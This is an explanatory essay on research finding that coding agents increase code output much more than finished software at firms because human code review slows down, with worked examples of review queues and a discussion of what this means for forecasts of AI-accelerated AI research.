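# What slow code review implies for forecasts of AI-accelerated software and AI research

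## How software gets from written code to release, and what forecasts expect of AI

AI tools can now write code much faster than people can, and many forecasters expect this to speed up software engineering and, soon after, AI research itself. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that firms adopting the most autonomous of these tools wrote much more code but finished only slightly more software, because human review of the code slowed down. This raises the question of whether the forecasts still hold.

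Software engineering includes deciding what a program should do, writing it, checking it, putting it into use and keeping it working for years afterwards. Outsiders picture the writing, but what happens to the code afterwards also matters a good deal. One small change can illustrate the other steps.

### From work item to release

Suppose an online shop that takes card payments wants to let returning customers pay with a saved card. The change starts as an entry in a list, which many firms keep in Jira, a tracking tool from Atlassian. Atlassian's *Jira work items overview* calls the entry a work item (formerly "issue"), meaning a bug or an individual piece of work that a team must complete. A product manager, who decides what the product should do, might write "returning customers can pay with a saved card". If the item belongs to a larger effort, such as a faster checkout, the team groups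 it with related items under an epic. A developer then takes on the item.

Chen and Stratton use these entries as their main measure of finished software. An issue counts as resolved once its code is running in production, the live system that customers use. An issue for saved cards, for example, stays open until customers can pay with them, however quickly somebody writes the code.

The developer first makes a branch, a parallel version of the shop's code that she can change without affecting the live one. She adds a list of saved cards to the checkout page, writes the code that contacts the payment provider, and writes tests, which are small programs that run the new code and compare the result with the right answer. She saves her work in commits as she goes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes a commit as a set of related code changes with a brief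 description attached, which the team can later reverse. The project's repository holds all its code and keeps the whole history.

When she thinks the change is ready, she opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. (GitHub is a website where a large proportion of the world's developers share and discuss code.) The pull request contains her description of the change, her commits and the "diff", which shows what she added and removed. A server then runs automated checks. It builds the software with her changes, runs the tests and perhaps scans for security flaws. These checks need a colleague's attention only if something fails.

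Code review needs another developer, who reads the diff, comments on particular lines, and approves the change or asks for revisions. For saved cards, the reviewer might ask what happens when a card has expired since the customer's last visit, or whether the new code ever copies a full card number into a log file. The author answers, changes the code and submits it again. According to Google's published account of its practice, this exchange may take several rounds, perhaps over several days, and ends when the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me".

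Google asks for three approvals on a code change. A colleague confirms that the code is correct and comprehensible, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees to the change, and someone the company has certified in the programming language approves it. Usually one reviewer can give all three. For example, a senior developer who owns the payment code and holds the certification needs only one colleague's approval, while an intern proposing the same change also needs approval from an owner with that certification. The owner tends to consider different questions, such as whether the code will be hard to maintain and whether the team has the expertise to maintain it.

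Firms can build these rules into the software. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a setting that lets a firm block a merge until the owner of the affected code has approved it. Another setting cancels an approval if the author changes the code afterwards, so a person has to review even late corrections.

Once the pull request has the required approvals and has passed its checks, someone merges it, which applies the changes to the main branch. Sometimes a colleague has edited the same line differently in the meantime. In its glossary, GitHub calls this a "merge conflict," and someone must resolve it before the merge can go ahead.

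Merged code may not be available to users yet. GitHub's *About releases* describes a release as a version of the software that a team has packaged for other people to use. For a program that people install, this is a numbered version to download, while for the shop, releasing means putting the new version on the servers. An operations team does this, or an automated process that the team maintains. Before the release, the team tests the saved-card change together with everything else merged into the main branch since the last release. Merging, joint testing and releasing together make up integration. After integration, customers can pay with their saved cards and the work item is resolved.

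### Why firms require review

Google gives its engineers wide latitude in how they work, but it requires review for almost every code change, however small. The company admits that review delays new code and that engineers complain about it.

The obvious reason to review code is that reviewers catch mistakes early, when they take less time to fix. Google nonetheless puts more weight on whether other people can understand the code. Developers read a piece of code many more times than they write it, often years later, when its author may have moved to another team. The reviewer is usually the first person other than the author to look at a change, so review is the first test of whether it makes sense to anyone else. Review also spreads knowledge, and developers who become proficient in an area through it often go on to own that area and review other people's changes there. *Expectations, Outcomes,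 and Challenges of Modern Code Review* found a similar mixture at Microsoft, where developers and managers gave finding defects as their main motive, but the reviews had less to do with defects than they expected.

The saved-card change also needs review for an outside reason. Firms that handle card payments must follow the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, which requires a review of custom software before it goes into production, as SC Media explains. If people do the review, the reviewer must know review techniques and secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the change before release, according to the standard's text as reproduced on the website WithPCI. Because these conditions apply only to review by people, the standard leaves room for automated tools. Stanford University's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy* sets much the same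 conditions for the university's own payment software. Most software falls outside such rules, so firms that require a second reader for it do so by choice.

### Coding assistants and coding agents

AI first entered this process through coding assistants, which suggest code while a person writes it, in the editor or in a chat window. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first to be widely used. Demirer and colleagues assign its original autocomplete function to a single step, writing lines of code. The developer on the saved-card change would still have decided which files to edit, accepted or rejected each suggestion, run the tests and put together the pull request herself.

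Coding agents, which carry out extended programming tasks largely on their own, spread from early 2025. Developers use them in two ways. A developer can describe a task and then approve or correct the agent's work as it explores the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. She can also hand over the task and work on something else. For example, she can assign a work item to the agent GitHub introduced in May 2025, as she would to a colleague. The agent starts a virtual machine in the cloud, finds and edits the relevant code, runs the tests and places its commits in a draft pull request, then notifies her that the work is ready to review. Some products support both uses, so the distinction is blurry in practice. By the end of 2025, according to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, agents were taking on longer problems by dividing them among sub-agents, typically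 one to set up the tasks and track progress and several to write the code.

So an agent can do everything from writing the first line of code to opening the pull request. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, a person must still review the agent's pull request before it can merge, and neither kind of tool is involved in the release. They use the term "full automation" only for a step where the AI's output needs no human review. With an agent, the developer who assigned the work is reading code she did not write, and so is whoever reviews it after her.

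The best-known measure of how much AI agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR rates a task by how long a human expert would need for it, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR staff member, reports that the longest time horizon METR had measured on software tasks by early 2026 was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. As models have improved since then, measuring them has become harder, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. When METR (2026) tried to compare work done with and without AI, so many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it that the researchers no longer trusted the result.

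In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. (AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better AI models.) They added much longer and more open-ended tasks, on which results were uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but did worse on tasks that called for judgment. METR had asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

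AI agents seem to do better on tasks where a computer can check the answer. A set of tests gives an agent a target, both in training and in use. It is harder to score whether the next developer will still understand a change two years from now, which Google's reviewers care about more than correctness.

### The feedback claim

In outline, the forecast is that AI speeds up coding, faster coding speeds up AI research, and that research produces better AI, which speeds up both coding and research again.

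Coding is central to AI-accelerated AI research because so much of that research is coding. To test a new training method, researchers have to write the training program, prepare the data, run the experiment and build the tests that compare the new model with the old. If an agent does the programming in an afternoon instead of a week, they can try more ideas. Some of those ideas lead to a better model, which makes a better agent, which speeds up the next round of experiments. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much of each gain carries over to the next step. If most of it is lost along the way, research may still go a little faster than before, but it won't necessarily keep speeding up.

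Some direct evidence supports the last step, from better AI to faster research. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. Those who worked with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight. But the pilot covered a single task, and a computer can measure success on it, the script's running time, without anyone's approval. The step is also far from complete. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial advance on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

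The Harvard finding bears on whether faster coding leads to faster research. "Coding" can mean producing code or producing software that works and that other people can rely on, and the simple form of the forecast treats these as the same. Agents plainly speed up the production of code, but research often needs reliable software, which also requires review and integration. If either of those steps is the bottleneck, the step whose limited capacity sets the pace of the whole process, then a faster agent mostly adds to the pull requests waiting for review.

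Research code is not always like the saved-card change. A researcher can run a one-off experiment from her own branch without asking anybody and throw the code away the next day. A change to the training system that a whole laboratory shares needs more care, because mistakes there can be expensive. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how AI companies divide their work between these two kinds of code. At least one team inside such a company describes the same pressure as ordinary firms. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* recounts a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who said that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but that verification, code review and security now do. Her team builds a product for customers, so its work is closer to the online shop's than to that of the researchers who train the models.

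## What Chen and Stratton measured

Chen and Stratton, both doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard, revised their paper during 2026, and the main result changed. The first version dates from January 7. In March, Jellyfish (2026), the software firm that supplied the data, announced that it was publishing joint research with Harvard economists. In a post, Nicholas Arcolano, Jellyfish's head of research, describes a preliminary version that covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. In that version, coding had become faster, but the companies hadn't shipped significantly more features.

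The August 4 version covers about seven times as many people and gives separate results for coding assistants and coding agents. It was the latest version when the press covered the study in October. For example, Hale (2026) wrote in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, an article on the technology site TechRadar, that review was the next bottleneck.

The current version is a revision of November 14. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, went through its results for readers of his newsletter on software development, and he reports larger effects than those of August, including a larger effect on finished software. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of a German programme on software architecture, gives the same numbers of developers and firms as Woodruff does. The two later versions compare as follows:

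| | August 4 version | November 14 version, according to Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Developers and other workers | about 700,000 | 720,542 |
| Work events | about 300 million | 445 million |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Lines of code, with agents | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests, with agents | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues, with agents | no significant rise; at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |
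| Resolved issues, with assistants | no significant rise | essentially zero |

Chen and Stratton probably changed which firms or records they included in the November data, besides adding five more months. The August data has 300 million events over 63 months, a little under 5 million a month. To reach 445 million by August 2026, the firms would have had to produce about 29 million a month from April onwards, six times the earlier average, and the November sample has 63 fewer firms. Even if the later months were much busier than the early ones, a sixfold jump is hard to believe.

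### The data

Jellyfish sells an analytics platform that companies use to track their engineering teams' work. Chen and Stratton use five types of record that the platform draws from the teams' existing systems: staff information, coding activity from services such as GitHub, work items from trackers such as Jira, calendars, and the use of three AI tools (GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). For a change like the saved-card feature, the records would show who took on the work item, when she opened her pull request and when the issue counted as resolved. The researchers can therefore follow work from the code to the finished product within a firm, and compare it with the date that firm started using AI. A study of a single task can show that a developer finished it sooner, but not whether her employer got more out of it.

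The firms are not a random sample. They all pay for engineering analytics, and the researchers' earlier work with the same supplier included only clients that had opted into research. Woodruff suspects that such companies are more disciplined than most. If so, they probably also take code review more seriously. A company that merges its agents' code after a quick glance might get more finished software from the agents, but also more faults. The results are therefore better evidence about well-run software departments than about the industry as a whole.

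Jellyfish has a commercial interest in the subject. In his post on the preliminary version, Arcolano advises managers to look for measures connecting engineering activity to business outcomes, which is close to what the company sells. But under the research agreement, Jellyfish could check the manuscript only for proprietary information, and it did not review the scientific content. Funding came from other sources, including a fellowship from the payments company Stripe and a programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences.

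### Comparing firms that adopted at different times

Chen and Stratton use a method called staggered difference-in-differences, which compares firms that use coding agents both with firms that don't and with their own past. The first comparison alone would be misleading because the two groups of firms differ in many ways, and the second is not enough by itself because other things change over the same months.

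Suppose the online shop gives its developers a coding agent in June, while a travel site spends the rest of the year getting approval for one. Before June, the shop's developers each opened 10 pull requests a month on average, and by the autumn they open 13. At the travel site the average goes from 8 to 9. Something other than the agent, perhaps a busy season, added one pull request per developer at the travel site. The method assumes that it would have added one at the shop as well, which leaves this as the effect of the agent:

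(13 − 10) − (9 − 8) = 2 pull requests a month

That is 20% of the shop's starting level of 10. The calculation uses only the changes, so it doesn't matter that the shop's developers opened more pull requests to begin with. A slump or a holiday that affects both firms equally also cancels out.

"Staggered" refers to the different adoption dates. Once the travel site gets its agent in December, the researchers can compare its progress with that of firms that are still waiting or never adopt one. Because hundreds of firms adopt at different times, the researchers can average many such comparisons, so an odd year at one company has little effect on the result.

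The assumption is that the shop, without the agent, would have changed as the travel site did. Nobody can observe this directly. If the shop bought the agent because it was about to start a big project, its developers would have written more code anyway, and the method would overstate the agent's effect. The method would understate the effect if a firm in trouble adopted agents early to save money while its output was already falling.

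Chen and Stratton defend the assumption by pointing to how companies buy software. A firm usually gathers information, gets approval from its security and legal departments and runs a small pilot before everyone can use a new tool. These steps take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. Two firms that wanted an agent on the same day might therefore get it months apart, almost by chance.

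This argument is reasonable, but it explains how long approval takes better than it explains a firm's decision to seek it. A firm whose managers are keen on AI may ask for an agent earlier and get it approved faster, and it may be changing other parts of its engineering at the same time. Chen and Stratton could only observe what firms chose to do; an experiment that gave agents to firms by lottery would settle the matter. The comparison also gets harder as agents spread, because the firms without one become fewer and are likely to be unusual.

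### How much more code developers wrote

In the August version, coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. All three effects were statistically significant, meaning chance variation between firms would rarely produce effects so large. Assistants raised lines by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was significant. The number of lines can jump when somebody adds a single large file, which may be why the rise in lines was not significant even though it was larger than the rise in commits.

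None of these measures counts useful code directly. An agent may take 200 lines to do what an experienced developer does in 50, and some developers save their work every few minutes while others wait until the evening. Pull requests are probably the best of the three, because a person, or an agent acting for one, submitted each one as ready for a colleague to read. Lines rose faster than pull requests in both versions, so the average pull request seems to have grown by about 6%.

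The August estimates are at the low end of recent research on AI and coding, and Chen and Stratton think this is because they date adoption by firm. In an earlier post on assistants, they counted every developer at a firm as an adopter from the day the firm began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor, including developers who never opened the tool. If half of a firm's developers use an agent and each writes 60% more code, the firm writes only about 30% more. Some developers may also have used AI through personal accounts before their employer bought a licence, which would make the measured change even smaller.

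So the 30% figure, or 44% in the current version, is for whole firms and doesn't show what an agent does for someone who uses it all day. Demirer and colleagues, who had data on individual developers' use of AI, found far larger gains in coding activity. But measuring by firm has an advantage for estimating what a firm gets out of agents. Developers who never use an agent may still lose time reading code that other people's agents wrote, and a study that followed only users would miss that loss.

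### How much more software firms finished

Chen and Stratton counted resolved epics (whole projects or features) as well as resolved issues. In August they found small increases in both after firms adopted agents, but neither was statistically significant. The data were inconsistent with an increase of more than 12% over the usual level, even though the same developers were writing 30% more lines of code.

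The November estimate of 13.7% is above that ceiling. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton call it borderline, which means the range of plausible values starts close to zero. If the range is symmetric, it ends near 27%. The firm that used to resolve 100 issues might then resolve between about 100 and 127, with 114 the best guess. That range overlaps with August's, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other.

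On the current numbers, firms with coding agents probably finish somewhat more software, but the increase is much smaller than the increase in code. The claim that they finish no more was too strong even in August, because failing to find a significant gain does not show that there is none, and Chen and Stratton had written only that the gains in coding did not fully carry over.

It is unclear why the estimate rose. Firms may need time to learn how to use agents, and the November data cover a longer period after adoption. Arcolano suggested something similar about the preliminary version, where he thought it might be too early for the larger measures to move. Better models could also have helped. But the sample changed between versions, and the firms that dropped out may have been ones where agents did little. Because these changes happened together, the rise is weak evidence for any one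 explanation.

One objection is that each issue may now cover more work. Before it had an agent, the shop might have written one issue for paying with a saved card and another for deleting an expired card. With an agent, a developer can do both in an afternoon, so the product manager writes a single issue. The shop then resolves one issue where it used to resolve two, so the count doesn't show the increase in output.

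Chen and Stratton checked for this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. If teams had begun to bundle more work into each issue, the average predicted time should have gone up after adoption, but Chen and Stratton found no evidence that it did. If teams had instead split their work into tiny issues for the agent, they would have resolved more issues without finishing more software, and the average predicted time would have fallen.

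*Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton's earlier paper on assistants, supports the same conclusion. They sorted about 17 million Jira issues into types of task based on their descriptions. An OpenAI language model labeled a 1% sample, and a smaller model trained on those labels sorted the rest. Before AI, 54% of an average worker's monthly tasks were of a type that AI tools could readily help with, meaning that they relied on coding and needed little knowledge of the particular company. Adopting an assistant raised this share by one percentage point. The kind of work that firms assigned therefore hardly changed, at least with assistants, so a resolved issue in one year seems roughly comparable to one in the next.

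The length check doesn't measure whether an issue was worth resolving. A corrected typo and a new fraud check each count as one issue. The fraud check would have a longer predicted time, but neither the count nor the predicted time reflects what it saves the shop. Arcolano notes that many companies have been cautious with AI and have used it for maintenance and old bugs instead of the features customers care most about. Those companies could resolve more issues without much benefit to anyone.

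The count could also be too low. Arcolano thinks developers may spend some of the time they save on more testing or on cleaning up old code that slows everyone down, and a feature built with that extra care still counts as one issue. Developers may also not bother to write a work item for a fix that takes an agent two minutes. Epics are a partial check on this because they represent things a firm set out to build, and in August they hadn't risen significantly either. But epics take longer to finish, so any effect would take longer to show up in them.

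### Staff numbers and bug reports

A firm can also use faster coding to manage with fewer people. If it finished the same amount of software with a smaller team, its issue count would stay flat even though each developer was getting more done. Whether this happened matters because Chen and Stratton compare the code that individuals write with the software that whole firms finish.

In the August version, Chen and Stratton measured a firm's total employment by counting the people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, and its engineering employment by counting active workers on Jellyfish. Neither number changed measurably after firms adopted agents. The data ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment and of more than 13.8% in engineering employment.

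The engineering estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizable fall in engineering employment. A firm that resolves as many issues as before with 13.8% fewer engineers gets about 16% more from each of them. The estimate for total employment is more precise, but it is a poor guide to engineering employment at firms where engineers are a minority. If one employee in five is an engineer, a firm could lose a tenth of its engineers and total employment would fall by only 2%. These results are evidence against mass layoffs due to coding agents up to March 2026, but they don't rule out a moderate reduction in hiring, which would also take time to show up in employment.

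The reported results show no clear sign that the extra code made the software worse. Woodruff reports that in the November version, bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, and the estimate was a slight fall. This surprised him, since two days earlier he had written that teams using AI ship more and that what they ship breaks more. According to Arcolano, the preliminary version also showed no sign that code quality was suffering.

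However, Jira bug reports are a limited measure of quality. They cover only faults that somebody noticed and wrote down, and a misplaced button can produce a report just as a failed payment can. The study has no data on outages, and one bad outage on a busy day could cost the online shop more than a year of small bugs would. In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer said that commits written by AI had caused outages at the engineer's company, which now requires a senior person to approve all such code. One case doesn't show how common this is. But since a few serious failures would barely change the number of bug reports, the steady number is only weak evidence that outages have not become more frequent.

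Some faults also take a long time to appear. Code that works but nobody properly understands may cause no trouble until someone has to change it, perhaps a year or two later. Coding agents have been in wide use only since early 2025, so even the November data cover little of that period.

### Newer models

The data in the August version end in March 2026, and those in the November version end in August 2026. Neither version covers the models released in the autumn, and both average over many months in which developers used much weaker agents than they have now. A firm that adopted an agent in the spring of 2025 counts as an adopter from then on, whichever model it was using.

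It is hard to say whether better models would change the result, but there is some evidence that they might not change it much. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes a November 17 paper by Yining Hua, also of Harvard. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks developers who had been using it had to return to an older model, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. The rate at which their work was merged into the main code barely changed. Hua also found no reliable increase in merged work after five model upgrades during 2026. Adopting a coding agent in the first place had made a much larger difference.

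Two and a half weeks is a short time, and developers had presumably used Fable 5 to write some of the code they merged in those weeks. The result is also what one would expect if review is the bottleneck.

Newer models may increase the amount of code more than older ones did, judging by Chen and Stratton's estimates. The estimated effects of agents on lines of code and on pull requests both grew by about half between the August and November versions, and the five added months had the strongest models. Because the sample changed, it is hard to know how much of that growth came from the models.

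## Why code review slowed down

After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests took longer to review, and reviewers sent more of them back. In August, Chen and Stratton estimated that average review time had risen by 49%. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), another AI-generated article, gives more results from their August version. Reviewers asked for changes on 13% of pull requests before adoption and about a quarter afterward. They also wrote 35% more comments on each pull request. The average size of a pull request did not change significantly, so reviewers did not simply have more to read each time.

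The November estimates, as Woodruff reports them, are a little higher. Comments per pull request rose by 38.6%. Pull requests took 56.1% longer to go from submission to approval, so a change that used to take two working days would take just over three. The wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9% and the active review by 58.5%. If the total consisted only of these two parts, its increase would be between 58.5% and 59.9%. Chen and Stratton probably included other time in the total, or calculated the three figures from slightly different sets of pull requests.

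The slowdown seems to have come with agents. Chen and Stratton report a review bottleneck only for agents. Jellyfish, in its post on the preliminary version, still said pull requests were moving through faster than before.

Code review may have slowed because developers submit more code, the code needs more repair, firms have tightened their approval rules, or too few people know the code well enough to review it. More than one of these is probably true. They call for different remedies, so it matters how much each contributes.

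### More pull requests

Developers at firms with agents opened 23% more pull requests according to the August version, and about 36% more according to the November version. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports similar growth from a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for software managers. Half of respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools, sponsored the survey. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. He argued that review is the only filter left now that anyone can turn an idea into code.

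A queue can grow much faster than the work coming into it. The following example is an illustration and not part of Chen and Stratton's model. Suppose the online shop's reviewers can handle 100 pull requests a week and its developers submit 70. If pull requests arrive at random times and some take much longer to review than others, a standard formula gives the average time each one spends in the queue, including the review itself:

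time in queue = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

This comes to 1/(100 − 70), or 1/30 of a week, which is 80 minutes in a 40-hour week. If developers submit 23% more, arrivals rise to 86.1 and the time rises to 1/(100 − 86.1), or 1/13.9 of a week, which is nearly three hours. That is about 2.2 times as long as before, even though the reviewers could still handle more pull requests than they receive. The wait grows because reviewers can't use a free Monday morning to review five pull requests that arrive on Thursday afternoon, and busier reviewers take longer to clear each pile.

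Real firms did better than this because they put more people on review. At the firms in the Harvard study, the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%, according to Pipeline Mag. Review capacity was therefore not fixed at these firms, although a LeadDev article on the research by Demirer and colleagues blames largely fixed capacity for the backlog. If the shop's capacity also rose by 14%, the time in the queue would be 1/(114 − 86.1) of a week, only about 8% longer than before. The exact figure depends on how busy the reviewers were to begin with, and some of the new reviewers may have reviewed very little. Still, a 23% increase in pull requests doesn't easily explain a 49% increase in review time once firms have added that many reviewers.

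The increase in comments is even harder to explain by the larger number of pull requests. A reviewer with a longer queue has a reason to write fewer comments on each pull request and let minor issues pass, but reviewers wrote more comments and asked for changes almost twice as often. Volume could explain part of the increase in active review time, since a revised pull request may have to wait again until the reviewer is free. It very likely also explains part of the longer wait for a first review.

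Larger pull requests would also take longer to review, and they seem to be a large part of the problem at some companies. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, another analytics company, on more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but the average pull request was 154% larger and review took 91% longer. In Jellyfish's earlier research, pull requests written with AI help contained only 18% more code. This small an increase is compatible with the flat average in the Harvard study. If a third of a firm's pull requests were AI-assisted and each was 18% larger, the average would grow by only 6%, which would be hard to detect.

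If higher volume alone explained the slowdown, adding reviewers would fix it. The shop in the example would need about 16% more review capacity to bring queue time back to 80 minutes.

### Drafts that need more repair

For every 100 pull requests that developers at a typical firm opened before they had agents, they opened 123 afterwards. The number on which reviewers asked for changes rose from 13 to about 31, while the number they accepted without changes rose only from 87 to about 92. This is a rough calculation from averages over many firms, but it suggests that most of the additional pull requests led to additional repair work.

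Chen and Stratton build their model around this combination of more drafts and worse drafts. The model treats developers' code as an intermediate product that the firm must still turn into usable software. AI can change how fast developers produce drafts and how good the drafts are. If a firm gets more drafts of the same quality, it can move some people from writing to reviewing and finish more software. If the drafts are also worse, each takes longer to review, and review can limit the firm's output even though coding is much faster.

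Suppose a change takes two hours to write and one hour to review. An agent that halves the writing time cuts the total from three hours to two, so the same team can finish 50% more changes. But if the agent's drafts take twice as long to review, the total is three hours again, and the team finishes no more than before.

Firms seem to have moved people as the model predicts. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. If all the time saved on coding went into review, developers must have spent about twice as long coding as reviewing before adoption, and roughly the same time on each afterwards. With assistants, by contrast, Chen and Stratton had found a slight shift towards coding tasks.

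These estimates also suggest that reviewers don't spend much more time on each pull request. Review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, so labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. Active review took 58.5% longer, but most of the extra time was probably spent waiting for the pull request's author to respond to comments or for a busy reviewer to get to the new version.

Even a small increase in work per draft can cause long delays when reviewers are already busy. Suppose the online shop has added no reviewers and receives 86.1 pull requests a week. If worse drafts reduce the number its reviewers can handle from 100 a week to 95, the average time in the queue rises to about 4.5 hours, or 3.4 times the original 80 minutes. At a capacity of 90, it rises to more than ten hours, or 7.7 times the original. If capacity falls below 86.1, the queue keeps growing for as long as submissions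 continue at that rate. If the shop instead had 14% more reviewers and each handled about 7% fewer pull requests than before, the average time in the queue would rise by roughly the 49% that Chen and Stratton measured.

Some evidence of worse code comes from automated checks, which don't become stricter when people distrust AI. O'Reilly cites an analysis of 28 million automated workflows by CircleCI, a company that builds and tests other firms' code. The share of successful builds had fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. But agents may run the checks on unfinished work more often than people do, which would lower the success rate without making the final pull requests worse. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* mentions open-source projects where a rise in poor AI-written submissions has taken up the core developers' time. Such projects accept code from strangers,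 so they are probably more exposed to this than companies are.

Reviewers might also comment more because developers are attempting harder changes with an agent's help. Chen and Stratton found that the average predicted length of issues didn't increase, which counts against this. Or the comments may be questions, which could lengthen a review even when the code is correct. A developer who wrote the code that handles expired cards can explain it in a sentence, while one who had an agent write it may have to work out the answer first. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as ones written by people.

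If poor drafts are the main cause, better models should help. Pipeline Mag quotes Chen and Stratton as writing that, if the effect works through quality, relief "would require improvements in the technology itself." But Yining Hua found that better models barely affected how much work developers got merged, which counts against this view. Perhaps newer models have improved mainly at passing tests, while reviewers mostly object to other problems, such as code that a colleague would struggle to follow.

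In the queue example, extra review capacity shortens the wait whether the backlog comes from more drafts or from worse ones. So Pipeline Mag goes too far when it also concludes that firms adding reviewers would be treating the wrong cause. But if the drafts are worse, the firm has to keep paying for more review on every change.

### Stricter approval rules

Reviewers may also be asking for more changes because they have become stricter. Pipeline Mag describes a junior engineer whose company began to require senior approval for AI-written code after outages. The only senior engineer who could approve changes on the junior's project had time to look at them about once a week. Under such a rule, a pull request can wait for days even if nothing is wrong with it.

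Amazon introduced a similar rule in its retail business in March 2026, requiring a more senior engineer to sign off any change that a junior or mid-level engineer had made with AI. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes the Financial Times on a briefing note that listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a series of incidents.

Rules like these would lengthen the wait for a reviewer, because fewer people could approve a change. They could also increase comments and requests for changes, since senior engineers may notice more and have been told to be careful. So the rules could produce all the review results even if code quality had not declined.

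However, formal rules probably don't explain most of the average effect. If many firms had reserved approval for senior engineers, the share of workers reviewing code would probably have fallen, but it rose. A rule requiring a second reviewer could have raised it, though. Clear rules also seem to be rare, since only 14% of respondents in Kerner's article said their organisation had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

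Reviewers can become more careful without a rule requiring it, and the bug reports suggest that some did. Each developer opened about 36% more pull requests while bug reports per developer stayed about level, so bug reports per pull request fell by about a quarter. If drafts had become worse and reviewers had been no more careful, each pull request would probably have led to more bugs. Woodruff had believed that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it with little scrutiny, but these results changed his mind.

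Reviewers elsewhere may have become less strict. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents began contributing. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Agents did seem to lead developers to test somewhat more and write much longer pull request descriptions. The study is much smaller than Chen and Stratton's and covers repositories instead of whole firms, but it shows that review doesn't always become slower and stricter when developers use agents.

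It is hard to tell from averages whether drafts got worse or reviewers got stricter, partly because worse drafts can make reviewers stricter. Amazon changed its rule after outages, and a reviewer who has found several bad mistakes in agents' code will read the next pull request more suspiciously. A better test would give reviewers a mix of code written by agents and by people without telling them which was which. If they still sent back the agents' code more often, distrust of AI could not be the reason.

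A firm can relax a rule within a day, so this is the easiest cause to remove. Whether it should depends on how many outages the rule prevents, which the study can't show.

### Too few people who know the code

According to Woodruff, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the study. He argues that a firm therefore can't remove the bottleneck just by hiring, because its review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system. At the online shop, perhaps only two people know how the payment code works. If the shop hires five more developers, those two still have to review every change to the saved cards until the newcomers have learned enough to help.

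This is plausible, but the 82.8% is weak evidence for it. Someone familiar with the code will do most of the reviews in any small team where everybody works on the same program, even if nobody is overworked. It would help to know how often a randomly chosen colleague would have been familiar with the code. Woodruff gives 17.2% for this, but that is exactly 100% minus 82.8%, so he has probably misread the figure. Firms may also choose familiar reviewers because they are quicker, even though others could do the job.

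Scarce knowledge also can't explain the slowdown by itself. The payment code had only two experts even before the shop bought an agent, when reviews were faster. But the shortage can explain why firms didn't absorb the extra work more easily. They moved a good deal of labour into review, and pull requests still waited about 60% longer for a reviewer. We would expect this if many of the additional reviewers couldn't approve the waiting changes or needed longer to understand them. In the junior engineer's project, an extreme case, only one person could approve changes, so adding junior reviewers would not have helped.

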